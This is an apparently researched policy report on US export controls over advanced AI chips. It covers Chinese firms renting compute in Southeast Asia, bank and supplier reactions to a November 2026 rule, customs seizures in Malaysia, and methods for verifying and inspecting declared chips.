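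INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, obtained newer chips in Indonesia. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* traced them from Nvidia to Aivres, a California server builder partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, and then to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat. Indosat paid about $100 million for 2,304 chips in 32 racks, which INF Tech was to use. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

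The large internet companies operate on a different scale. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, mostly in data centers leased from non-Chinese owners. Its sources said the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. The timing is some of the best evidence that a US rule caused the move. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips, was an exception and trained its models in China.

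In December 2025 the same newspaper reported that Tencent was using most of the approximately 15,000 Blackwell chips that Datasection, a small Japanese company, owned at a site near Osaka. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* described ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore. The equipment would cost more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia responded that the export rules were designed to allow such clouds.

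Alibaba's arrangements are harder to quantify. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Speedmatrix is one of the six related companies that Washington put on the Entity List along with Megaspeed International.

The table compares the cases that have chip counts against the 12,000,000 TPP that a foreign site may now supply without a license. The calculations treat each Blackwell chip as a B200 and assume that each of the 300 servers held eight H100s.

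| Customer | Place | Reported chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | 3 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | About 2,300 | 7 |
| Tencent | Near Osaka | Most of 15,000 | Up to 45 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 (planned) | 108 |

All four would need a license today. ByteDance's plan alone would provide about a fifth as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, even on the earlier generous assumption that Huawei's chips were all 910Cs. Rented chips may therefore matter a good deal to the leading Chinese developers, though neither China's import figures nor the smuggling estimates include them.

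### Did subsidiaries buy hundreds of thousands of chips?

Between May 2025 and May 2026, some exporters may have believed that they could sell the best chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a license. The most widely quoted estimate of these sales is "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, a Reuters story, attributes the estimate to one unnamed industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain and also describes the number as unclear.

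Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". An anonymous paper that circulated in Washington just before BIS issued its guidance warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Neither gives a verifiable count. South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350X as the products at issue, but these are chips that subsidiaries could have bought, not necessarily ones they did buy.

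An Nvidia official gave Reuters a different account, saying the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already imposed a license requirement on it by letter. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company without changing the published rules.

Both accounts could be true. Such a letter binds the company that receives it, and most Nvidia chips reach customers through server builders. If the letter covered only Nvidia's own exports, a server builder could still have concluded that it was free to sell to a subsidiary. The letter isn't public, so outsiders can't check what it covered. AMD did not immediately respond to Reuters.

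A rough check shows that the estimate is at least possible. The lowest number that fits the phrase is about 200,000. At $40,000 each, 200,000 B200s would cost $8 billion, about 7 percent of what Nvidia's data center business now takes in per quarter. At 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, they would draw:

200,000 ÷ 8 × 14 kW = 350 MW

A minister quoted in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) said that Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Some of that is probably future demand, but even a small part of it would be enough. So neither money nor electricity rules the number out. This is a weak test, however, because a figure of 20,000 would also pass it.

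The estimate may also overlap with the rental cases. Someone who sees servers going to Malaysia for ByteDance's use might count them as a subsidiary's purchase even though a cloud company owns them. Adding the "hundreds of thousands" to the chips in the rental reports, or to the smuggling estimates, could count the same hardware two or three times.

### The November 2026 rule as a natural experiment

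A natural experiment is a change that lets researchers compare people it affected with similar people it did not. The rule of November 19 does not allow this comparison for Chinese customers. Five countries suddenly needed licenses and their neighbors did not, but the limit on remote access applies in every foreign country, so no group of Chinese customers escaped it.

The timing also makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. BIS announced the rule on November 16, amid the Megaspeed affair and Jensen Huang's resignation, so bankers and suppliers had several reasons to become cautious that week. The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* concerns a $2.8 billion loan that the two banks helped make in 2025 to a data center operator that had done business with Megaspeed. The banks might have tightened their terms without any new rule.

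Share prices fell first. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17.

On November 26 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The report did not mention Brazil, the fifth country on the list. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) adds that Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply, and Nvidia did not immediately comment.

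Some sellers went further than the rule, which allows rentals below the threshold. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers would no longer supply neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out) if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies. American suppliers reacted similarly to earlier listings, when they also dropped Chinese customers that were on no list. A seller could lose far more by misjudging a small order than by refusing it.

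### Banks as enforcers

Lenders have reacted at least as strongly as suppliers, because they depend on the chips too. 方 (2026) explains in *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸* that banks financing a data center rely mainly on its future income and its equipment for repayment. A data center that never receives its chips earns no income.

*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a November 25 Bloomberg report on four troubled loans worth about $7.8 billion. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) gives details of the Thai loan. Reuters later described two more in a story AsiaOne carried as *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

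| Borrower and site | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders are waiting |
| Aolani, Singapore-based | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reassessing it |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent (expected) | A credit fund stepped back |
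| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None reported | The sale of shares in the loan to other lenders has stalled |
| PaleBlueDot, South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders are asking whether it needs a license |

Bridge is the clearest example of a change in mood. In October, The Business Times (2026) reported in *Bain’s Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* that Bridge had already tried to raise its loan from $2.8 billion to at least $5 billion and now wanted still more. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan had added a clause on US chip exports by November 18. Faisal explains that the clause makes Bridge responsible for complying with the controls and could let lenders declare a default if it fails to comply.

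The last two rows help separate the effects of the rule's two parts. Zankore, a joint project of Indosat, Nokia and Nvidia, has no reported Chinese customer. Its lenders worry mainly because Indonesia now needs licenses, although they also ask about remote users. PaleBlueDot is based in California and its site is in South Korea, so the five-country requirement doesn't apply to it. Only the limit on serving Chinese companies can explain its lenders' question. Each part of the rule therefore seems to have its own effect, though two loans are very little evidence.

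中财网's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026) reports that Citi, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three big banks have also begun asking existing data center clients to disclose who ultimately uses the chips. OCBC, one of the Singapore banks, found no major problems and said that most of its data center business served large American cloud companies.

This helps Washington because a bank can demand a customer list that BIS would struggle to get from abroad. A borrower can refuse, but then it has to find money elsewhere. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore whom Reuters interviewed, expects some lenders to require a US license before a borrower can draw money for chips.

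How much of the region's business is at stake depends on the definition. The bank Natixis counted $3.6 billion in loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants, or 7.5 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity at roughly 32 to 63 percent. A site with an American owner and a Chinese tenant, such as one of Bridge's, may count in one figure but not the other. The capacity range is probably the better guide to who uses the computing power, but its width shows how uncertain the estimate is.

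AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. But Faisal found no report of a canceled loan as of late November. The total combines delays and cancellations, even though a three-month delay has very different consequences from a cancellation.

A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source said operators had reserved more electricity than they had customers for, because the possible profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. If so, some of the lost capacity would never have been needed.

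Reuters' sources describe companies as cautious but not pulling back. From January to December 2, borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centers, 45 percent more than in 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total shows little about the rule's effect. Analysts at S&P, a credit rating company, expect lenders and operators to stay careful even if Washington withdraws the rule. If they are right, the rule will have a lasting effect on where companies build.

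### Has demand moved to other countries?

So far, no Chinese customer is confirmed to have left one of the five countries for an unlisted one because of the rule. The rule can't be the reason for the South Korean site for Xiaohongshu, which looks like such a move, because Bloomberg reported on the site in September, two months before BIS acted. Tencent's chips near Osaka are older still. Both projects show that Chinese companies were already renting outside Southeast Asia, which would make a later move easier.

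Three weeks is also too short to show whether customers have moved. A customer can switch to an existing cluster in days if one has room, but a site for 36,000 chips takes a year or more to build. A lease signed after November 19 in a country such as Japan, by a customer that previously used data centers in Malaysia, would be evidence of a move.

The remote-access limit would still apply to a customer that moved there. Chinese companies are more likely to change how they divide their work. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and do more of their inference (running finished models for users) abroad, where they could split it among sites below the threshold.

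*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

The chips already in Southeast Asia are a more immediate concern. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An honest buyer in the region may need a license and a loan, which are both hard to get at the moment, while a smuggler needs neither. Unless BIS licenses resales quickly, the rule could therefore push some chips that are now rented out lawfully into the gray market, though nobody has reported this happening.

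Much depends on how BIS handles license applications. Reuters' sources say neoclouds are scrambling to get licenses while the owners of the data center buildings ask who must apply. As of early December, no count of applications or approvals was public.

### What outsiders cannot check

The reports mix planned, ordered, installed and rented hardware, so their figures can't meaningfully be added together. A contract for 36,000 chips, for example, doesn't mean that all of them are running. For most of the cases above, nobody outside the companies knows how many chips the customer used in a given month.

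Learning what the customer did with the chips is harder still, because a cluster that trains a new language model can contain the same servers as one that answers shoppers' questions. Mustaffa's industry sources note that Malaysia also hosts ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops. Electricity use can hint at the difference, since training keeps chips busy around the clock, but a popular chatbot does that too.

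Company accounts rarely help identify customers. ByteDance is private, and a listed provider such as Datasection may disclose a large contract without naming the customer, so reporters have to rely on people who know the deal. Nvidia's accounts record a sale to a server builder or cloud company, not the tenant three steps down the supply chain. Its latest figures also need some caution. According to a report on 方's page, the company told US regulators on December 4 that its quarterly filing would be late and that it had found a material weakness in its financial controls. It is also reexamining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan.

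Most accounts of the frozen loans rely on reporting by Bloomberg, and most accounts of the shipment halt rely on reporting by the *Financial Times*, so many of these articles do not independently confirm the events.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that when BIS announced the rule, it gave no figure for how much computing power restricted users had obtained. License applications should eventually give BIS better numbers than any newspaper has, but it may not publish them.

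### Is rented compute safer than sold chips?

The argument for tolerating rentals starts from physical control. A chip in Johor is beyond the Chinese government's reach, and its owner can end a customer's access within minutes, which nobody can do with a chip in Shenzhen. Washington also has leverage over the provider, because the provider will want more American chips. In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) argues that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the US government had chosen, and for good reasons.

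The objection is that the controls were meant to deny a capability, and a rental delivers it. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes Southeast Asian data centers as a source of computing power that Chinese companies need to compete with American ones in training models. Once a model is finished, its developer no longer needs the chips that trained it. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur reportedly planned to return with a few hundred gigabytes of results. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, 300 gigabytes take:

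300 × 8 ÷ 1 = 2,400 seconds

That is 40 minutes, and no provider can recall the file afterward.

The off switch is therefore more useful against some kinds of work than others. If a company rents a cluster for three months to train a model and the provider cuts it off after one, the company loses two-thirds of the computation it had planned, though it can save its progress and continue on other chips. It loses nothing if the cutoff comes after three months, because the model is complete. A company that runs a chatbot for paying users needs chips every hour, so a cutoff hurts it immediately.

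The case for rentals is therefore much stronger for inference than for training. Apart from its exemption for recommender systems, the November rule doesn't distinguish between the two, because its threshold is based on the chips, not their use. If SemiAnalysis is right that training will move back to China while inference goes abroad, the chips that remain in foreign data centers will be used for inference, where an off switch works best.

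A provider also has to be willing to cut off a customer's access. A large cloud company with thousands of customers can drop one, but a neocloud that borrowed $480 million to serve a single tenant may go bankrupt if it does. Purush points out that an operator that loses a major customer still has to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest. Providers have the strongest reason to ignore problems at commissioned data centers, which probably supply much of the computing power in the largest reported cases.

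People disagree partly because they compare rentals with different alternatives. Renting out a B200 in Malaysia is almost certainly safer than selling it to a company in China, which could use it for years for any purpose. But the US government does not allow that sale. If Chinese developers would otherwise have no B200, the rental adds to what they can do, and the ability to cut off access only limits how long they can do it.

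Supporters of rentals reply that refused customers would turn to Huawei chips and help pay for a supply chain outside US control. This is a good argument about the 2030s, but it is weaker for the next year or two, when high-bandwidth memory is so scarce that Huawei would struggle to replace capacity on the scale of ByteDance's Malaysian plan. Beijing is also steering customers to domestic chips regardless of what Washington does.

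Foreign providers have not yet faced a large test of whether they would cut off a Chinese customer on American instructions. They will face one at the deadline of February 17, 2027, by which operators above the threshold must have a license or stop serving their Chinese tenants. Some of those tenants provide most of their operator's rental income.

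## Enforcement in the field: finding diverted chips in smaller countries

American officials who suspect that servers have left a warehouse in Malaysia must rely on the Malaysian government to check, because only the host country can open a crate at its airport, search a building or demand a power company's records. Many host countries have little experience with export controls and strong reasons not to deter data centers.

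### What a host country stands to lose

Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion in data center investment in the first half of 2026, which was 43.9 percent of all the investment it approved, up from 0.4 percent in 2021 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Teoh also cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts total investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

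Malaysia also has a semiconductor trade with the United States worth RM233 billion, about $57 billion. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1, 2026 that the country would enforce its export laws to protect that trade, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He also rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing. China's commerce ministry had already expressed "grave concerns" about parts of an October 2025 trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to work with Washington on export controls. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anwar called the new US restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now.

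The government also lacks basic information. Teoh notes that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and that data centers don't have to disclose who uses them. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of names. For now, the government has ordered the operators of 117 approved data center projects not to do business with Megaspeed and the six related companies on the US Entity List, but the order doesn't cover companies that Washington hasn't yet identified.

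### Malaysia's permit rule and its seizures

Malaysia began to regulate AI chips passing through the country in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin chips needed a permit, effective immediately (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The rule relies on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. A company must notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods or use them for a "restricted activity".

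The announcement sounds broader than the law behind it. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* that a restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese internet company that wants servers for a chatbot is not obviously building such weapons, so an exporter could argue that there was nothing to report. The ministry said in 2025 that it was considering adding the chips to the control list, which would end that argument because listed goods need a permit whatever their use.

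A permit application must include the manufacturer's export classification and a reexport license from the country of origin. A shipper without a US license can't complete the application, so Malaysian officials don't have to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer is acceptable.

Customs officers have caught at least two large shipments since then, both in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Goods in such a zone can change planes without formally entering the country, so customs collects no duty on them and has less reason to inspect them. The Straits Times reported that officers seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million in June 2026. On October 15 they found 30 more, worth about $12.2 million, in transit between two Asian countries without a permit. Fortune reports that customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one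 in June. Officials called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment but did not name the origin or destination country.

The October servers cost about $407,000 each and the June servers about $180,000, so the June servers probably contained older or fewer chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total value seized in cases linked to the syndicate at $25 million. The two shipments account for nearly all of that, which suggests that authorities seized little or nothing from the syndicate's other attempts.

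Customs seized about 800 chips, assuming eight per server. The $25 million value of the seizures is less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for servers in 2024 and 2025. The seizures and the trade records cover different periods, and part of the gap may have legitimate causes, but the two seizures are unlikely to have stopped most of the traffic. They do show that ordinary customs officers can find falsely labeled servers.

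### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore can bring its fraud cases without tracing the servers, but its investigators still need records from other countries. Teoh reports that on November 12, 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. US officials have described a joint inspection of Megaspeed that June. Both accounts could be true, because a joint visit doesn't oblige either side to share its files.

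Malaysia has also waited for information from abroad. On November 10 Johari said that his government was not investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, because it had no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later his ministry said that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant had not cleared the company, and that it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported a wider review on November 19. A government that waits for a formal request will investigate only what another country already suspects, and Washington may hold back evidence while it builds its own criminal case.

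The United Arab Emirates made an agreement with Washington before most of its chips arrived. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to receive up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. That is nearly as many chips as ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia through Aolani. Avellar and Grunewald mention that G42 is developing a framework to show more clearly what customers use its chips for, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

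An arrangement like this is easier to supervise than Malaysia's data center industry because one large buyer operates a few known sites and wants more chips every year. But it depends on a host country that accepts limits on its ties with China, and Anwar has rejected any limits that would keep Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. The arrangement also does nothing about small traders. The lawyer David Rybicki named the Emirates as a transit country for controlled technology, and a reporting duty for G42 would not reveal a reseller's shipment through Dubai.

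### The limits of BIS's own staff

BIS has too few people to fill the gap. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $190 million to control exports of every kind of civilian technology with military uses. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the earlier budget. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully close the gap, partly because the bureau's technology is also outdated. They therefore prefer methods that private companies can carry out under BIS supervision.

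Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private audit firm, accredited by BIS, that would be responsible for detecting diversion. These firms could hire inspectors faster than a government agency can. But the importer would choose and pay the auditor, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS would therefore have to reinspect some sites itself and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed obvious problems.

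### Nine ways to check declared chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten verification methods that could be in place within about a year. One measures how quickly a chip responds to a distant server. The other nine work without any change to the chip.

| Method | Who carries it out | In use already? | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Similar checks exist | Low |
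| On-site inspection | BIS or an auditor | Yes | High |
| Remote video | BIS or an auditor | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | BIS or an auditor | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Random return requests | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, the owner ships them | No | High |
| Enhanced KYC checks | The exporter or an auditor | Yes | Medium |
| KYC audits | Exporters and auditors file reports, BIS reviews them | Similar checks exist | Medium |
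| Line-of-business checks | An auditor, using the customer's declaration | Similar checks exist | Low |
| Audits of cloud capacity | The cloud provider reports to BIS or an auditor | No | Medium |

The auditors in the table would need accreditation from BIS, which has no such system yet. A high rating means even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find the method difficult to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated buyer could get around it, and a low rating means a moderately well-funded buyer could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald assigned the ratings by judgment, without testing the methods.

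**Document tracing** follows a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building. The reviewer first checks that the license, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement name the same buyer, quantity and destination, then compares those details with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Smugglers can forge all of these records, and the trail becomes hard to follow once a foreign reseller owns the goods. The method is therefore most useful for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

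Before **an on-site inspection**, the company submits its license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the people who will guide the inspectors. The inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, confirm that the machines work and look for signs of replaced labels. They then file photographs and a report. Inspections take a lot of labor, and a company can fake what inspectors see. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers. The high rating makes sense only if inspectors check identities and switch machines on.

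**Remote video** lets auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. Fixed cameras, each with its own digital certificate, film the racks. Every camera is in view of another, so that tampering is visible. During a live session, the auditor asks employees to do something unplanned. Nuclear inspectors have long used sealed cameras to watch stored material. The main weakness today is that AI-generated video can imitate a live feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, since a cheater would then have to fake the output of two different systems at once.

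In **an auditor-directed walkthrough**, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor chooses where to go, which rack to open and which serial number to show. The auditor may also ask the employee to hold up a code to prove that the video is live. This requires no permanent cameras and is cheap enough to use after any suspicious report, but the auditor can't feel whether a server is warm, and a convincing replica might pass.

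Under **random return requests**, BIS picks serial numbers from a registry and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established shipping company. Staff there check the chips and send them back. The disruption should be small, because data centers already replace chips that fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that about 0.45 percent needed replacement each year.

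BIS has no such registry of owners, and one that covered resales abroad would need foreign governments' help. The deadline may also be too generous. Shenzhen is about a four-hour flight from Kuala Lumpur, so a courier could bring one missing chip back in a suitcase and hand it to the shipping company in Malaysia. Carrying dozens of chips at once would be much riskier, which is a reason to request them in batches.

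**Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks** take place before the sale. The exporter collects details of the buyer's registration, owners, directors, data center addresses and intended use, and checks the names against US restriction lists. Software can search corporate records for hidden connections, but it misses any owner who does not appear in its data. The checks also can't show what happens to the chips after delivery.

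In a KYC audit, exporters upload a report on every customer that has bought more than a set number of chips. A BIS system compares the reports with shipping records and flags customers with no report, and BIS officers review the riskiest cases. The comparison with shipping records matters most because an exporter who wants to avoid scrutiny might not report a customer that has passed the limit.

**Line-of-business checks** compare a customer's declared use of the chips with its business registration and accounts. These checks would probably have exposed Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in Florida, because a realtor has no obvious need for hundreds of AI chips. They are much less effective against a front company that calls itself a cloud provider, because real cloud providers also buy thousands of servers.

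**Audits of cloud capacity** deal with customers who rent. The provider collects allocation logs and bills for each customer and calculates:

total operations = peak speed × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer might rent 757 H100s, the most that a foreign site may supply to Chinese companies without a license, for 90 days. With 16-bit numbers each chip can perform 990 trillion operations per second, and 40 percent utilization is a plausible assumption for training:

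990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 757 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about seven times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. To check compliance with the US threshold, an auditor would look at the largest number of chips the customer had at once. The total shows how much work those chips did. The main weakness is that a customer can divide its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud, but competitors in different countries have little reason to start on their own.

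### How many machines an inspector must check

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose 5 percent of a large site's chips are missing. Each random check then has a 95 percent chance of finding a chip where it should be. The probability that 59 checks find at least one gap is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

So 59 checks reveal that chips are missing about 95 percent of the time. The number of checks needed is nearly the same for a site with 2,000 chips as for one with 36,000, and depends mainly on the share that is missing. If a fifth of the chips are gone, 14 checks are enough, but if only 1 percent are gone, the inspector needs 299.

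The calculation assumes that the serial numbers and the equipment are real. If inspectors recognize a replica only half the time, 59 checks have about a 78 percent chance of finding a gap, and they need 119 checks to get back to 95 percent. If they never recognize one, even checking every machine won't reveal the gap.

Inspectors must also spread the sample across servers. Smugglers usually move complete servers, so the eight chips in a server tend to be present or missing together. An inspector who checks 59 chips by opening eight servers has made only eight independent checks, which give about a 34 percent chance of finding the gap. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers restores the chance to 95 percent. At ten minutes per server, that takes about ten hours, or one day for two inspectors.

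The inspector has to draw the sample from a list of the machines that should be at the site, because missing machines can't be picked from those on display. This is why Johari's request for a list matters. BIS has records of quantities and buyers from license applications and export filings, but these show what companies shipped over time, not what is at a site today. Only data centers with advance approval from BIS must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

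### Nvidia's inspections of its Asian buyers

Nvidia can compare what it sold with what it finds at a site, and it can refuse the next order. In July 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that the company had drawn up a list of approved Asian buyers after pressure from Washington. Tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan excluded more than half of its previous customers there, who can reapply if they make changes. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) says that Nvidia sent inspectors into the field and called customers to check whether their businesses were genuine.

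Phone calls will catch only careless front companies, since anyone can hire someone to answer. Field visits are better, but Nvidia visited several Megaspeed sites in 2025 and then publicly defended the company. An approved-buyer list depends less on catching lies, because a new company can't buy directly until it has shown what it does, though it can still turn to a reseller.

Nvidia went further on November 30. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's monitoring software, and that the company will continue to visit customers after delivery. Cloud providers must also join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software so far covers somewhat more than 100,000 chips, fewer than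 Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

Some of Nvidia's existing conditions seem to have worked poorly. Teoh reports that Nvidia's cloud partners must limit their Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Yet Tencent reportedly used most of Datasection's chips near Osaka, and ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 chips through Aolani. Either these providers were not partners, the limit applies to all of a provider's services together, or Nvidia did not enforce it.

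More checks also slow down honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. He supports additional safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

### Sites that nobody has declared

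In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. After that failure, it began to use many kinds of information to assess a country as a whole. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies a similar idea to unauthorized data centers. It divides the methods for finding them into those that need little or no help from the host country and those that need its permission or rules about hardware.

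Electricity use is a promising way to find large sites. At 14 kilowatts per server, the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance would draw 63 megawatts before cooling, and a power company would know about a connection of that size. Data centers also tend to draw steady power day and night, unlike offices. But 757 H100s need just under one megawatt before cooling, which is easy to mistake for the demand of a small factory.

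Malaysia has tested this method on Bitcoin miners, who also run hidden rooms full of computers. Officials there reported in 2025 that the national power company had found nearly 14,000 premises since 2020 that were stealing electricity for mining. This shows that a utility can find fairly small computing sites, but the company found these partly because the miners bypassed their meters. An operator of smuggled AI chips who pays the electricity bill would attract much less attention, and one who rents space in a declared data center would add little to the center's total electricity use.

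Satellite images can reveal construction, large cooling units, backup generators and new power lines. Epoch AI already uses them, together with building permits, to estimate the capacity of very large data centers. But those sites are known, and their operators mostly do not try to hide them. Using satellite images to find unknown sites is still largely a proposal, and it would work poorly for a few dozen servers in an existing warehouse. The images also cannot show which chips are inside a building or who rents them.

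Investigators can also start from the seller. Researchers have searched online marketplaces for controlled chips, though mainly to estimate how many were for sale. A customs service could pose as a buyer, ask for photographs of the serial numbers and have Nvidia look up the original customer. The reseller that advertised 80 servers in Malaysia in October 2026 would be an obvious candidate. This approach costs little, but a fraudulent seller may send old photographs, and a careful one will deal only with people it knows.

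**Customs risk scoring** ranks shipments by features common to earlier smuggling cases, such as a new freight company, an unusual route or a declared value too low for the weight. Customs services already do this for drugs and counterfeit goods. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of 10,000 shipments contain hidden servers, and the score selects 200 shipments that include 8 of those 10. Officers would then find servers in 4 percent of the shipments they inspect, compared with 0.1 percent if they chose at random. A real service would need confirmed seizures to learn which features matter. Malaysia's two cases are a start, but smugglers who read about them can change their labels and routes.

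An anonymous tip started Singapore's $390 million fraud case, but paying for tips is less tested for AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to. For a fine the size of Applied Materials' $252 million penalty, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. However, a warehouse worker who reports a shell company might get nothing, because the company may have no money to pay a fine. A host country could instead pay informants a share of the value of the seized goods. Five percent of the October shipment would be about $610,000, a large sum for most people who handle freight.

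### What a small customs service could do first

A service with few inspectors should use records to decide where to send them. A practical sequence would be:

1. Require importers to report each AI server's serial number, owner and address. Importers do most of the work, and an ordinary form is enough to begin with.
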